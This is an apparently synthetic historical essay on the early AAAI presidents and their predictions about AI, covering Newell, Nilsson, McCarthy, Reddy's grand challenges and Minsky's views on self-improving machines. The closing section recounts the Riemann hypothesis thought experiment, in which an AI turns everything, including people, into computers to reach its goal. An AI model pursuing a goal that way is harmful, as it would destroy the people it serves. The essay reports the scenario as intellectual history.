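# The first presidents of the AAAI (1979 to 1999) and their views on AI's future

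## Who the presidents were and what records they left

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society for people who study how to make machines behave intelligently. Researchers in the United States founded it in 1979. In 2007 it became the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, keeping its initials but dropping "American", which its executive committee thought too limiting for an increasingly international field.

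Thirteen people led the AAAI between 1979 and 1999. John McCarthy had given the field its name, and he, Allen Newell and Marvin Minsky had all taken part in the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that historians usually treat as the field's beginning. Many of the thirteen said in public how far they thought AI would go, whether machines would surpass people and what would happen to work. They spoke in settings ranging from packed conference halls to interviews decades later, which affects how much weight each statement deserves.

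### Why researchers wanted a society

Through the 1970s AI researchers had one regular gathering, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), held every two years. Raj Reddy, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the programme in 1977 and the whole conference in 1979, in Tokyo. In *The Origins of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI)*, Reddy (2005) recalled that choosing sites, managing money and cajoling volunteers convinced him that the field needed permanent administration and an institutional memory. AI researchers could have joined an existing computing society, but Reddy thought that winning acceptance there would take too much time and effort.

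Bruce Buchanan, who chaired the 1979 programme and later became the AAAI's third secretary-treasurer, remembered the same frustration. In *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, Buchanan (2005) wrote that IJCAI became active before each conference and then shut down. On the way to Tokyo that summer, Reddy gathered Buchanan, Donald Walker and Woody Bledsoe at a restaurant in Menlo Park, California, to settle the details. Reddy chose Walker, who had kept IJCAI's books for years, as the first secretary-treasurer. Agreeing on a name took longer. Some AI researchers disliked the term "artificial intelligence", and some outsiders found it inflammatory. The founders kept it because nobody had a better one, and because the initials AAAI could gain some prestige from their similarity to AAAS, the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

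The new society held its first conference at Stanford University in August 1980. In *Reflections on the First AAAI Conference* (2005), Robert Balzer, who ran the programme, said the conference succeeded because of its timing, as the field was blossoming and had no annual conference.

Reddy and the other founders spread the presidency over three people so that experience would carry over. A president-elect, a president and a past president served together, and Reddy compared them to a company's chief operating officer, chief executive and chairman. The clearest record of the president's own duties is *To do as president* (McCarthy, 1983), a private list that McCarthy drew up around the time he took office. It includes a quarterly message to members, a presidential address, small specialised workshops, the executive committee's agenda and possible visits to agencies that funded research. Later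 presidents also dealt with government. Minutes that AAAI (1993) published show Patrick Hayes agreeing to organise a meeting on a statement of AI's place in national science and technology policy.

### The thirteen and their terms

AAAI's list of past officers gives the terms below. The last column shows the year of each address in the society's web collection.

| President | Term | Main research | Address in the web collection |
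|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Newell | 1979–1980 | Programs that solve problems as people do | None |
| Edward Feigenbaum | 1980–1981 | Expert systems | None |
| Marvin Minsky | 1981–1982 | General theories of how minds work | None |
| Nils Nilsson | 1982–1983 | Robot planning and logic | None |
| John McCarthy | 1983–1984 | Common-sense reasoning in logic | None |
| Woodrow (Woody) Bledsoe | 1984–1985 | Automatic theorem proving | 1985 |
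| Patrick Winston | 1985–1987 | Learning from examples and analogies | None |
| Raj Reddy | 1987–1989 | Speech recognition | 1988 |
| Daniel Bobrow | 1989–1991 | Language understanding and knowledge representation | 1990 |
| Patrick Hayes | 1991–1993 | Logic for everyday knowledge of the physical world | None |
| Barbara Grosz | 1993–1995 | Dialogue between people and computers | 1994 |
| Randall Davis | 1995–1997 | Expert systems and reasoning about devices | 1996 |
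| David Waltz | 1997–1999 | Computer vision and reasoning from remembered cases | 1998 |

The first six presidents served one year each, which gave them less time than their successors to address the field from office. Since 1985, each president has served two years as president-elect, two as president and two as past president. Winston was the first to serve under this rule. The AAAI gives no reason for the change. For its 1992 conference, AAAI (2023) lists Hayes as president, Grosz as president-elect and Bobrow as past president, which fits the dates of their terms. This account ends with Waltz, the last president to take office before 1999, when Buchanan succeeded him.

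Most of the presidents worked in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit statements and reasons over them by rules. Newell's early programs established this approach. His Logic Theorist of 1956 searched for proofs by transforming one symbolic expression into another, using rules of thumb to choose among the possible steps (Laird and Rosenbloom, *In Pursuit of Mind*, 1992). Bobrow's 1964 program Student solved algebra problems stated in English, according to a newsletter in Dr. Dobb's. When these presidents predicted what AI would do, they usually had such programs or their descendants in mind.

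### Boom and slump

An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to a narrow field such as medical diagnosis. Its builders interviewed doctors, geologists or financial planners and turned what they learned into linked rules such as "if A, B and C hold, but D does not, follow path E." In the early 1980s investors decided that expert systems could make money. New firms sold them, software for building them, and Lisp machines, which were computers designed around Lisp, McCarthy's programming language.

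The journalist George Johnson attended the AAAI's 1984 convention in Austin, Texas, and described it in *Machinery of the Mind* (Johnson, 1984). One brochure in the exhibition hall read "We've built a better brain", and some of the salesmen reminded him of carnival barkers. McCarthy, who had just finished his year as president, rubbed his eyes as he sat through a demonstration.

The boom paid for much of what the society did. Buchanan told its council in 1984 that membership had grown from 3,000 to 6,100 in a year, according to the council news in AAAI's magazine. Trade shows and advertising brought in substantial income, and surpluses, chiefly from tutorials, built an endowment of more than $5 million. Some presidents also had a personal stake in the boom. Feigenbaum and his colleagues started two expert-systems companies in 1980 and 1981, a period that overlaps with his term. This is a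 reason to check his commercial predictions carefully, though his optimism may still have been sincere.

Reddy wrote that a "bubble" in the mid-1980s drew in people hoping to get rich, and that many of them disappeared in the "AI winter", when funding and interest collapsed. Grosz (2005) recalled in *Whither AI* that the euphoria was over and various expectations had gone unmet by the time she took office in 1993. Researchers still worried about a winter. A president's audience therefore went from having rising budgets in 1985 to needing reassurance in 1994.

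### Newell's rule for the presidential address

Newell's message to members, *AAAI President's Message*, opened the first issue of *AI Magazine* in 1980. The editors meant the magazine for the public as well as for members. Newell wrote that he had no precedents to follow, but he was already sure that his first address as president "should be devoted to our science, not our society."

"Society" there means the AAAI, so that remark may exclude only the association's own business, such as membership figures. But Newell also wrote that the address should look inward at what researchers knew about intelligence and computers, "not outward at our place in the larger society". That excludes jobs, public fears and the social effects of AI too. He left such matters to the president's message.

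Newell gave his presidential address at Stanford on 19 August 1980 and published it as *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1981). He said a presidential address could discuss the state of the society or the state of the science. He thought the science was the right choice, because the AAAI's main business was to help AI become a science. He also said he was trying to set expectations for later presidents.

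The rest of the talk was an example of what he wanted. Computer scientists already described a machine at several levels, from electronic devices through circuits up to the symbols in a program, and Newell proposed one more on top, the knowledge level. At that level an observer ignores how a system works inside and predicts its behaviour from its knowledge and goals, on the principle that an agent will select an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. People predict each other's behaviour this way all the time, for example when they expect someone who knows about cars to fix one. Newell then drew consequences for AI practice, philosophy and the use of logic. None of the paper's section headings concerns employment or when machines might match people.

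Later presidents seem to have largely followed Newell's precedent. McCarthy's plans for his own year suggest that he shared the instinct, whether or not he got it from Newell. His candidate topics for an address were the "epistemological problems of AI" (roughly, what a machine must know, and in what form) and the search for generality. He also wanted researchers to discuss their own progress instead of arguing with outsiders. Almost two decades after Newell, Waltz (1999) was still telling the field what its research had neglected, in *The Importance of Importance*. Bledsoe bent the rule a little by describing a personal dream in *I Had a Dream* (1986), but the dream was of a machine that acted like a human being, and he said expressly that he had not been dreaming of profit, national advantage or help for the poor.

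The precedent matters most for interpreting what the addresses leave out. A president who said little about jobs in an address may have thought about them a good deal but considered the occasion wrong. Newell himself made forecasts elsewhere. Essays and interviews are often better sources for the presidents' views on work and society.

### How much each kind of record can show

A speech given in office is good evidence of what a president chose to tell the field on a known date, in front of people who could object. It is weaker evidence of what the president privately believed, since a president also has to consider morale and sponsors. The surviving set of addresses is also incomplete. AAAI invites every president to give one, but its web collection begins with Bledsoe in 1985 and lists nothing by Winston or Hayes.

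A missing entry does not prove that a president didn't speak. Newell's address is absent from the collection, although *AI Magazine* printed it, and Johnson was in Austin when McCarthy spoke to a full auditorium about common sense. Winston appeared on a panel of past, present and future presidents while in office, but Winston (1986), *President's Panel*, takes up only one page of the conference proceedings. Even less survives of the talks and panels by the field's leaders at the first conference, in 1980. Reddy regretted that nobody had kept a written record of them.

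At a briefing for companies in 1997, Winston predicted that AI's great scientific breakthroughs were still ahead, according to the MIT News article *Speakers discuss past, present and future of AI*. He added that if AI was a hundred-year enterprise begun in 1950, the year 2000 would be the halfway point. The forecast conveys his mood, but it is less useful than a dated one because it is hard to say what event before 2050 would have proved it wrong.

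An extended argument can be useful even if its conclusion has not come true, because a reader can judge each premise separately and see how much of the argument still holds. The fullest example from this group is Nilsson's case that AI would end most paid work. Hayes's arguments were more defensive. *Current Research of Pat Hayes* lists several of his replies to supposed proofs that AI is impossible.

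Recollections need the most caution. *AI Magazine*'s anniversary issue in 2005 printed reflections by Feigenbaum, Nilsson, McCarthy, Bobrow, Grosz and Waltz, among others, according to the contents listed in dblp's *AI Magazine, Volume 26*. Two years later Nilsson interviewed Feigenbaum for the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), some 26 years after Feigenbaum's presidency ended. Such sources are good evidence of who met whom and why, but poor evidence of what somebody expected in 1981, because the speaker already knows how things went. Records can disagree even on simple facts. The biographical note to Buchanan's memoir gives his term as secretary-treasurer as 1986 to 1992, while the AAAI's list gives 1987 to 1993.

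Second-hand reports have a different weakness, even when the reporter was in the room, because the wording may be the reporter's. Johnson wrote in 1984 that McCarthy was certain an artificial mind would arrive, "perhaps decades or a century hence", but that range is Johnson's phrasing and not a quotation from McCarthy. In the vaguer remark that Johnson quoted directly, McCarthy said progress had been slower than he had hoped, though perhaps no slower than he had expected.

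## What the presidents told the field while in office

In their addresses and messages from 1981 to 1998, the presidents gave few dates for human-level AI, meaning AI that can do mental work about as well as people can. Most of them told researchers what to work on next, so a reader has to infer their expectations from their advice. Nilsson and Reddy also discussed how AI might affect the public.

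### Nilsson's computer individuals

In his August 1983 address, *Artificial Intelligence Prepares for 2001*, Nilsson (1983) proposed that the field build a "computer individual". AI programs of the time usually started up, worked on one problem and stopped, and the next run began with the same knowledge as the last. A computer individual would never be turned off, and it would keep a model of the world and learn from its own experience. Nilsson argued that a project to build one would stimulate research, presumably because the machine would need perception, planning, language and learning together, which researchers usually studied separately.

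AI agents in 2026 have part of this. Many keep notes between sessions and can work unattended for hours. But developers do most of the training beforehand and later replace each model with a new one, so what an agent learns on the job mostly stays in its notes.

Nilsson also went outside the limits that Newell had set in 1980 for a presidential address. He compared AI with nuclear physics in the 1930s, warned against ill-considered laws that would restrict AI research, and said that scientists had a duty to inform the public about it. Anyone who takes the comparison seriously might want more law, and earlier, than Nilsson did. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as moonshine. Chemists in Berlin split uranium five years later, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945. Nilsson's two recommendations fit together, since a public that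 understands a technology is less likely to demand laws in a panic. But a researcher who explains the field also has an interest in keeping it unregulated.

### The dead duck

Nilsson spent much of the address defending a version of symbolic AI. He wanted to attach special procedures and data structures for particular problems to a system's explicit statements. To check whether 7 is less than 12, for instance, a program can use the computer's own arithmetic instead of proving it from axioms, then treat the answer as one more fact.

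Minsky had attacked the logical part of this picture in his own 1982 address. He objected that rules have exceptions, and a dead duck became the standard example. A system given the rule that ducks can fly and the fact that a certain bird is a duck will infer that the bird can fly, which is false if the duck is dead. The programmer can restrict the rule to live ducks, but a duck with clipped wings or with its feet frozen into a pond can't fly either, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end.

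Classical logic makes the problem worse because it is monotonic, meaning that any conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. Adding the fact that the duck is dead therefore cannot remove the conclusion that it flies. If the premises also include the rule that dead things don't fly, they entail a contradiction.

Logicians were developing an answer. In a non-monotonic logic, the rule becomes "ducks fly unless something is abnormal about them", and the system assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. When it is given the fact that a duck is dead, it marks the duck as abnormal and withdraws the conclusion that it flies. In *We Need Better Standards for AI Research*, McCarthy (1984) expected these methods to make it easier to extend a set of axioms without rewriting it. But somebody still has to specify what counts as abnormal, and working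 out that nothing abnormal applies can take a lot of computation.

Minsky remained unconvinced. In a later essay, *Logical vs. Analogical*, he granted that work on well-defined problems had produced many successful applications, but wrote that symbolic systems were still too constrained to deal with exceptions to rules. He blamed researchers' excessive concern with consistency and provability. Alex Pentland and Martin Fischler were also irritated. Their article, subtitled "Up Against the Wall, Logic Imperialists!", appeared in the same magazine issue as Nilsson's address.

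In *Reconsiderations*, his contribution to the magazine's 2005 anniversary issue, Nilsson retracted or modified several points he had made in 1983 and accepted that AI had many important parts besides high-level reasoning. He still believed in building whole, integrated systems, such as mobile robots, and this part of the computer-individual proposal has held up best.

Minsky's criticism about exceptions has held up better than Nilsson's defence. Today's language models learned to handle dead ducks from a vast amount of text about ducks and death, without anyone writing them a list of exceptions. Explicit logic is still important in mathematics, where exceptions of this kind don't arise and computers use it to check proofs.

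### McCarthy's complaints about research

McCarthy, the new president, published a message titled "Artificial Intelligence Needs More Emphasis on Basic Research" in AI Magazine's *Vol. 4 No. 4* (1983), the same issue as Nilsson's address. He thought that too few people were doing basic research compared with the number working on applications, and that the balance was worse than in older sciences. He argued that fundamental conceptual advances were needed both for human-level AI and for the applied goals that groups in the United States, Europe and Japan had set themselves for the next ten years.

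This message was unwelcome during a commercial boom. McCarthy had been harsher in his private list of plans for his term, where he wrote that sponsors were distorting the field but that "it's really more our fault than theirs." The AAAI later set up a Committee on Basic Research, chaired by McCarthy. Its first concern was to help companies that applied AI start their own basic research.

McCarthy had planned four messages but wrote two. The second, on standards, came out in the autumn of 1984, and he admitted that it had repeatedly come close to becoming a paper. He described a "Look, ma, no hands" syndrome, in which a researcher reports only that a computer has done something no computer had done before. Often the program had solved a single sample problem, so a reader could reasonably suspect that the programmer had tuned it to that problem and did not know whether it would solve any other.

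McCarthy's remedy was to make AI more like an experimental science. He said authors should state how general their programs were, referees should try the programs where they could, and students should repeat published work and look for simple cases where it failed. He thought the most valuable results identified a mechanism that some class of problems needed. His example was alpha-beta search, which lets a game-playing program skip moves that cannot affect its choice. Without it, he wrote, a program sometimes has to examine the square of the number of positions it would otherwise examine, so 1,000 positions could become 1,000,000.

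McCarthy offered two tests for language understanding. In one, he would give researchers an alphabetical list of the words in a news story and in a set of questions about it. After they had prepared their program for that vocabulary, he would give them the story and the questions. In the other, a program had to find the population of Palo Alto by working through the ordinary user interface of a database of 1970 census figures. McCarthy thought both tests were quite hard and that passing them might deserve a prize. Current language models can routinely do tasks like these without seeing the vocabulary first.

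McCarthy thought that a suitably qualified Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, would be enough to convince sceptics that human-level AI had arrived. But he said the questioner should have advice from someone who knew how the program worked. Without it, the questioner would be like a person watching a stage magician, sure that there was a trick but unable to find it. He also insisted that challenge problems of any kind were no substitute for scientific criteria. Reddy would soon give challenge problems a much larger role.

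McCarthy's notes for his 1984 address on common sense survive in a computer file, *What is common sense?* (last saved in 1988). The headings include "pass the salt", the separation of facts from programs, and AI's overlap with philosophy. He saw these topics as the missing basic research.

### Bledsoe's machine friend

In his 1985 address, *I Had a Dream*, Bledsoe described his dream of a computer with eyes, ears, arms and legs. He imagined it recognising faces and using written and spoken language fluently, and he thought it might become a person's friend or a helpful assistant. He had first had the dream 25 years earlier, around 1960, and he gave no deadline for achieving it. The address is therefore good evidence of what drew him to the field, but not a forecast that can be checked against a date. Computers that can hold a conversation are now ordinary, but robotic arms and legs are less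 advanced.

### Reddy's grand challenges

Reddy's 1988 address, *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, is the easiest to check. Research funders wanted to know what AI had achieved and what further funding would bring. Physicists could ask for a giant particle accelerator, and biologists for money to read the human genome, but AI had no goal that a politician could grasp as quickly. Reddy responded by naming several "grand challenges", hard goals that the public could recognise and whose success or failure anyone could judge.

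| Challenge | Reddy's criterion | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Champion chess machine | Beat the world champion | Met in 1997 |
| Mathematical discovery | A computer finds a major result | Met |
| Translating telephone | Speakers of two languages, such as Japanese and English, converse in real time | Largely met; phones translate live calls, with some delay and some errors |
| Accident-avoiding car | Sensors prevent 80 to 90% of fatal accidents and add less than a tenth to the car's price | Partly met; automatic braking is common and driverless taxis operate, but fatal accidents have not fallen by anything like that much |
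| Learning from a textbook | Read a chapter of a first-year college text and answer the questions at the end | Met in substance |
| Learning by watching | See a person assemble an appliance, then do the same | Close; robots do factory work, but this exact test is harder |
| Self-replicating factory | A small set of machine tools makes most of the parts for a whole factory from local materials | Not met |

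Reddy forecast that a machine would become chess champion in about 1998. He based the date on players' ratings, which measure strength from results. The ratings of the best chess machines had been rising by about 45 points a year. At that pace they would gain 450 points in ten years, so the forecast implied that machines were roughly 450 points behind the champion in 1988. Under the standard rating formula, a player 450 points weaker expects to score 1/(1 + 10^(450/400)), or about 7 points in every 100 games.

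IBM's Deep Blue met the chess challenge in May 1997, when it beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. Reddy's prediction was off by a year, whereas Newell and Herbert Simon had predicted in 1958 that it would take ten years. Reddy could extrapolate from a long record of computer chess ratings, which had risen largely because of faster hardware, and hardware kept improving. Few of the other challenges had a comparable measure.

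McCarthy's worry about challenge problems still applies to Deep Blue. His private list had distinguished chess "as sport" from chess as a "drosophila", the fruit fly that geneticists study to learn about heredity in general. Deep Blue won by examining some 200 million positions a second. Its win settled the sporting question but revealed rather little about how people think or how to build a machine that can do anything else.

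Mathematics took longer. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but few mathematicians would have ranked it among the major questions of their subject. The problems solved in late 2026 are clearly major. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed the next day. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, appeared in November 2026.

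The two learning challenges show that a criterion can look clear and still prove hard to apply. A current model can answer the questions at the end of a first-year physics chapter, but it learned most of that physics in training, and Reddy wanted a system that learned by reading the chapter. Giving a model a chapter on something new comes closer to his test, and models often do well at that too.

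Robots are less far along. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) described a humanoid that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and packing parts is easier than watching someone assemble a food processor and then building one. Robots already help to make other robots, but they depend on people and on a worldwide supply of components. Reddy's challenge was largely to remove that dependence.

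### Knowledge as wealth

Reddy also expected that by 2000 everybody could have a computer that cost less than $1,000 and contained an intelligent assistant. Such a machine could bring expert knowledge to people who had never been able to pay for it. He thought of knowledge as a form of wealth that its owner can give away and still have, so in principle rich countries could share it with poor ones at little cost to themselves.

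Feigenbaum objected that the people who own the knowledge may not want to share it. Owners who share their knowledge still have it, but they lose exclusive access, which is often what makes it worth money. As a founder of expert-systems companies, Feigenbaum was well placed to see this.

In the 2000s Reddy helped lead the Million Book Project, which scanned books in several countries and made many of them free to read online. Copyright limited what the project could release, which is roughly the difficulty Feigenbaum had in mind.

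The forecast was half right. Shops were selling computers for under $1,000 before 2000, but only about half of American households owned a computer of any kind in 2000, and the share was far lower in poor countries. An assistant that could discuss almost any subject did not reach the public until late 2022. The argument over sharing remains unsettled. Some companies, many of them Chinese, now let anyone download their models, while the developers of the strongest models sell access but keep the models private.

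### The last four addresses

In his 1990 address, *Dimensions of Interaction*, Bobrow criticised the habit of treating an intelligent program as an isolated thinker. He wanted more research on how systems communicate and coordinate with one another and with people. The address contains no long-run forecast.

Grosz took a similar view in 1994. *Collaborative Systems* argued that computers should become partners in solving problems, and that designers must build in the ability to collaborate from the start because they cannot patch it on later. She too gave no timetable. Developers have since only partly followed her advice. They first trained language models to predict text, and added most of the training in how to work with people afterwards.

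Davis (1996) asked what intelligence is and why it evolved, in an address with the deliberately ungrammatical title *What Are Intelligence? And Why?* He looked at rival definitions within AI and at the minds of other animals, and concluded that intelligence is many things. This conclusion implies some caution about naming a single date when machines will match human intelligence, but Davis made no long-run forecast.

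In his 1998 address, *The Importance of Importance*, Waltz predicted that within 20 years affordable computers would have enough power to match human abilities, "at least in principle". He showed a chart from the roboticist Hans Moravec on which computers were approaching the level where chimpanzees, humans and whales were clustered. Moravec put the brain's power at about 100 trillion operations a second. In 2018, a graphics card costing around $1,000 could reach that figure, at least for the simple arithmetic that neural networks use, so the hardware forecast was correct by Moravec's estimate. Other estimates of the brain's power differ by factors of thousands.

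Waltz gave growing computer power much of the credit for AI's practical successes, and said that speech recognition had needed few new ideas since the 1970s. That fits poorly with McCarthy's case for basic research. But Waltz did not claim that better hardware would bring intelligence with it. He thought AI was neglecting most of what brains are for, which in his view was choosing quickly what to do in order to survive. He was glad that the "narrow focus on logic alone" had gone, but he still complained that programs began with a tidy description of a situation. He thought most of the intelligence lay in getting from a messy scene to that description.

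Waltz used the game of Go as his example. People play it by recognising patterns on the board, and he said that programs would not threaten human champions "anytime soon". Eighteen years later, in March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. It had learned to judge positions from millions of examples and from games against itself.

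## Forecasts and essays on machines that equal or surpass people

The presidents were bolder about AI's future when they weren't addressing the AAAI. Newell and Minsky had published forecasts years before the society existed, and several others used books, magazines and interviews to discuss machines overtaking people.

### Newell's ten-year limit

In November 1957 Newell's collaborator Herbert Simon gave a talk to a society of operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like supply and production. The talk appeared in 1958 under both men's names. It contained four predictions for the next ten years, none of which came true in that time. Sullivan (1997) checked them in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a few months after Deep Blue's victory, and the table updates that check.

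| Predicted for 1968 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Happened in 1997, 39 years after publication |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | Sullivan's nearest match was the Robbins proof of 1996; AI proved theorems of undoubted importance in 2026 |
| A computer writes music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date; programs have fooled listeners since the 1990s, but that is a different test |
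| Most theories in psychology take the form of programs, or of statements about programs | Not met; computer models are influential, but most theories are still verbal or statistical |

Sullivan noticed a difficulty with the second prediction. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, but a person had posed it, so the program had not "discovered" anything. People had also posed the famous conjectures that AI settled in 2026, so AI did not "discover" those either.

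In the talk, Simon and Newell also made a vaguer forecast, that in the "visible future" machines would handle the full range of problems to which people had applied their minds. As Muehlhauser (2016) pointed out in a study of old AI forecasts, this phrase doesn't give a timetable, although the four dated predictions suggest that they meant decades. One reason for the optimism was a belief that chess contained the essence of intelligence, so that a machine that mastered chess would have mastered most of the rest, but Deep Blue mastered chess without doing so.

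Newell's later writing contained fewer dates. He gave "Fairytales" as a talk in 1976, at a dinner for his new professorship at Carnegie Mellon, and *AI Magazine* reprinted it in 1992, the year he died. He called computing "the technology of enchantment" because it could put a little intelligent behaviour into ordinary objects. He imagined brakes that knew how to stop on a wet road, street lamps that could give directions, and small boxes that worked out a person's income tax. He expected this because computers were becoming smaller, faster, cheaper and more reliable at once. Newell thought society would have to survive trials before getting its reward, as people in fairy tales do.

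Anti-lock brakes, satellite navigation and tax software are now so ordinary that few people call them AI. "Fairytales" was a better forecast than the 1958 list, perhaps because it relied on an existing hardware trend and did not require a machine with general intelligence.

Bobrow and Hayes surveyed their colleagues for *Artificial Intelligence: Where Are We?* (1985). In his reply, Newell (1985) expected scientists to study the information processes involved in observing, theorising and testing, and then to build systems that did those things. Scientists would increasingly work one level up, on the systems, and the boundary between science and AI would become "increasingly fuzzy". This fits parts of mathematics in late 2026 fairly well, where mathematicians choose problems, direct teams of AI agents and try to understand the proofs they produce. Laboratory sciences have moved less far because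 people or machines still have to carry out the experiments.

### What Minsky did and didn't predict

Minsky, who died in January 2016, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In a 1967 book he was convinced that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. A generation from 1967 ends in the 1990s, so the second forecast failed. By 1982, according to American Heritage (2001), he was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

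Minsky probably never made his most notorious forecast. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot in California. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years, and that a few months after reaching genius level its powers would be "incalculable". Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser traced the denial through two histories of AI and a later interview in which Minsky called the quotation made up. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and had spent much time with Darrach, complained that the article described demonstrations that never took place. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

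Minsky had a motive to deny the printed forecast because it was embarrassing, and no known recording shows what he said. But the reporter was so careless that the article is weak evidence of anyone's exact words. The 1967 book is a better guide to what Minsky expected at the time, and it was also optimistic.

### Programs that improve themselves

In an article on AI in the September 1966 *Scientific American*, Minsky gave a reason to expect machines to overtake people. The magazine reprinted the central passage fifty years later, in *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. Minsky wrote that a program could improve itself substantially only if it had some understanding of how it solved problems and could recognise an improvement. He saw no inherent reason why a machine could not do both. Such a program could treat self-improvement as one more problem to solve. The programs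 of 1966 could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, but once they passed that limit he expected "a rapid evolutionary process".

Minsky also thought it unreasonable to suppose that machines would become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop", in a sentence that *The Mind of the Machine* quotes from the same discussion. Nothing about the human level of ability would make a machine's progress end there. He left open whether people could keep control of such machines, "assuming that we would want to".

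The idea was not new, since the mathematician I. J. Good had described an "explosion" of machine intelligence in 1959. Its weak point is the word "rapid". Each improvement a program makes to itself may be harder than the last, in which case progress could be steady or even slow down. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research, so Minsky's condition is at least partly met. Researchers still disagree about how much this has sped up progress.

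In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Minsky responded to people who thought machines could never equal or surpass humans. They often said that a computer does only what its programmer tells it to do. Minsky replied that this was already untrue in practice. The General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon had built with Cliff Shaw in the late 1950s, let a programmer list the kinds of things to try without knowing which would work. The programmer also gave it advice about which situations were better, and the program moved towards them step by step, like a person climbing a hill in the dark. It could get stuck on a small peak, and Minsky observed that people do too.

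He treated creativity similarly, seeing no great difference between a genius and anyone who can follow an ordinary conversation, except that the genius had probably come across better ways of learning. A child who happened to get interested in how to learn, and not just in filling a pail with sand, could get better at learning, and a small early advantage would grow into a huge one. This is the self-improvement argument of 1966 applied to people. A machine could improve in the same way, and Minsky expected that "a generation later" researchers would be experimenting with programs that wrote better programs to replace themselves.

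Other critics said that computers don't really understand anything. Minsky answered that a person's idea of the number three is a web of skills with no single core. The skills include counting, matching one set against another and seeing a group at a glance, and someone who gets stuck with one can switch to another. Neither a program nor a child with only one definition of three would understand it. In a revised version of the essay, Minsky looked forward to machines that made up theories, "good or bad", about how they themselves worked. He thought that people's knowledge of their own minds was mostly the same sort of guesswork.

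These replies are good answers to the claim that machine thought is impossible. But they contain very little about how to build it, and the essay's only estimate of when it will happen is that rough figure of one generation.

### "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?"

Twelve years later, Minsky (1994) argued in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* that people should welcome being replaced by robots. His argument started from human death.

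Natural selection favours genes that help animals reproduce early, but does little to preserve genes that keep them alive long afterwards. Medicine had greatly raised the average human lifespan, but the maximum had stayed at about 115 years. Even if doctors could cure every disease, the body would still wear out, because cells make too many kinds of random errors to correct and the body has no master plan to check itself against. People would therefore have to replace their body parts. Replacing hearts and bones is only a difficult engineering problem, but a transplanted brain would be useless to patients because their knowledge and identity are in the old one.

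Minsky also thought that brains would run out of storage capacity. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had reviewed experiments on memory and found that people never stored more than about two bits a second for long. At that rate, someone who learned for twelve hours a day for 100 years would acquire about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Minsky therefore thought that a longer life would not be enough, and that people would want to add to their brains and eventually replace them piece by piece. He thought it should be enough for a replacement to reproduce what each part does for the others, without copying every molecule, because each system in the body has evolved to ignore most of the detail in the smaller systems below it.

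He thought such a thing could be built with nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble objects atom by atom. A million machines that each placed a thousand parts a second could assemble a trillion parts in about 17 minutes. If one machine could copy itself in a week, and its copies did the same, there would be more than a billion after 30 weeks. Because events in computer chips happen millions of times faster than events in brain cells, the new minds might think a million times faster than people, so that half a minute would seem like a year to them.

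Minsky dismissed the objection that machines would always lack some vital spark. He thought every proof of this assumed its conclusion. He agreed that the machines of 1994 lacked something, but he thought it was dozens or hundreds of ordinary ingredients.

He welcomed all this partly because he saw continuity in it. People who replaced themselves bit by bit would turn into machines without anyone having conquered them, so he saw no sense in talking about "us" and "them". He borrowed Hans Moravec's phrase "mind children" for the intelligent machines of the future. He also believed humanity had reached a plateau. He doubted that Einstein was a better scientist than Archimedes, and he did not want the results of such a long evolution to go to waste. Audiences were less keen, and when he polled several groups informally, at least three quarters of people seemed to feel that human lives were already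 too long.

Minsky's argument does not distinguish between two futures, one in which existing people gradually become machines and keep their memories and attachments, and another in which somebody builds new minds from scratch. Continuity is a reason to welcome the first, but whether to welcome the second depends on what the new minds care about. Minsky asked what mind children should know, how many there should be and who should decide. He complained that no ethical system was ready for such questions, and he did not pursue them further.

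Events have also happened in the reverse of the order he described. Three decades later, capable AI runs on ordinary chips in data centres, but nobody has built a general-purpose machine that assembles things atom by atom or replaced a working brain. If these systems are minds, they have arrived well before the continuity with humans that was supposed to make them welcome.

### The Riemann hypothesis machine

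People often credit Minsky with a much darker example. Somebody asks a powerful AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. More computing power makes success more likely, so the AI turns everything within reach into computers, including people. The AI isn't hostile to them, but its goal gives it no reason to spare them.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook attributes a version of this idea to Minsky. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that it "possibly originates" with him in slightly different words. No dated text by Minsky containing it has turned up. The earliest traceable written version is in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who does not mention Minsky. Yudkowsky introduced it as an example of a failure that people often asked him about, so something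 similar was probably already circulating in conversation, and Minsky may well have started it.

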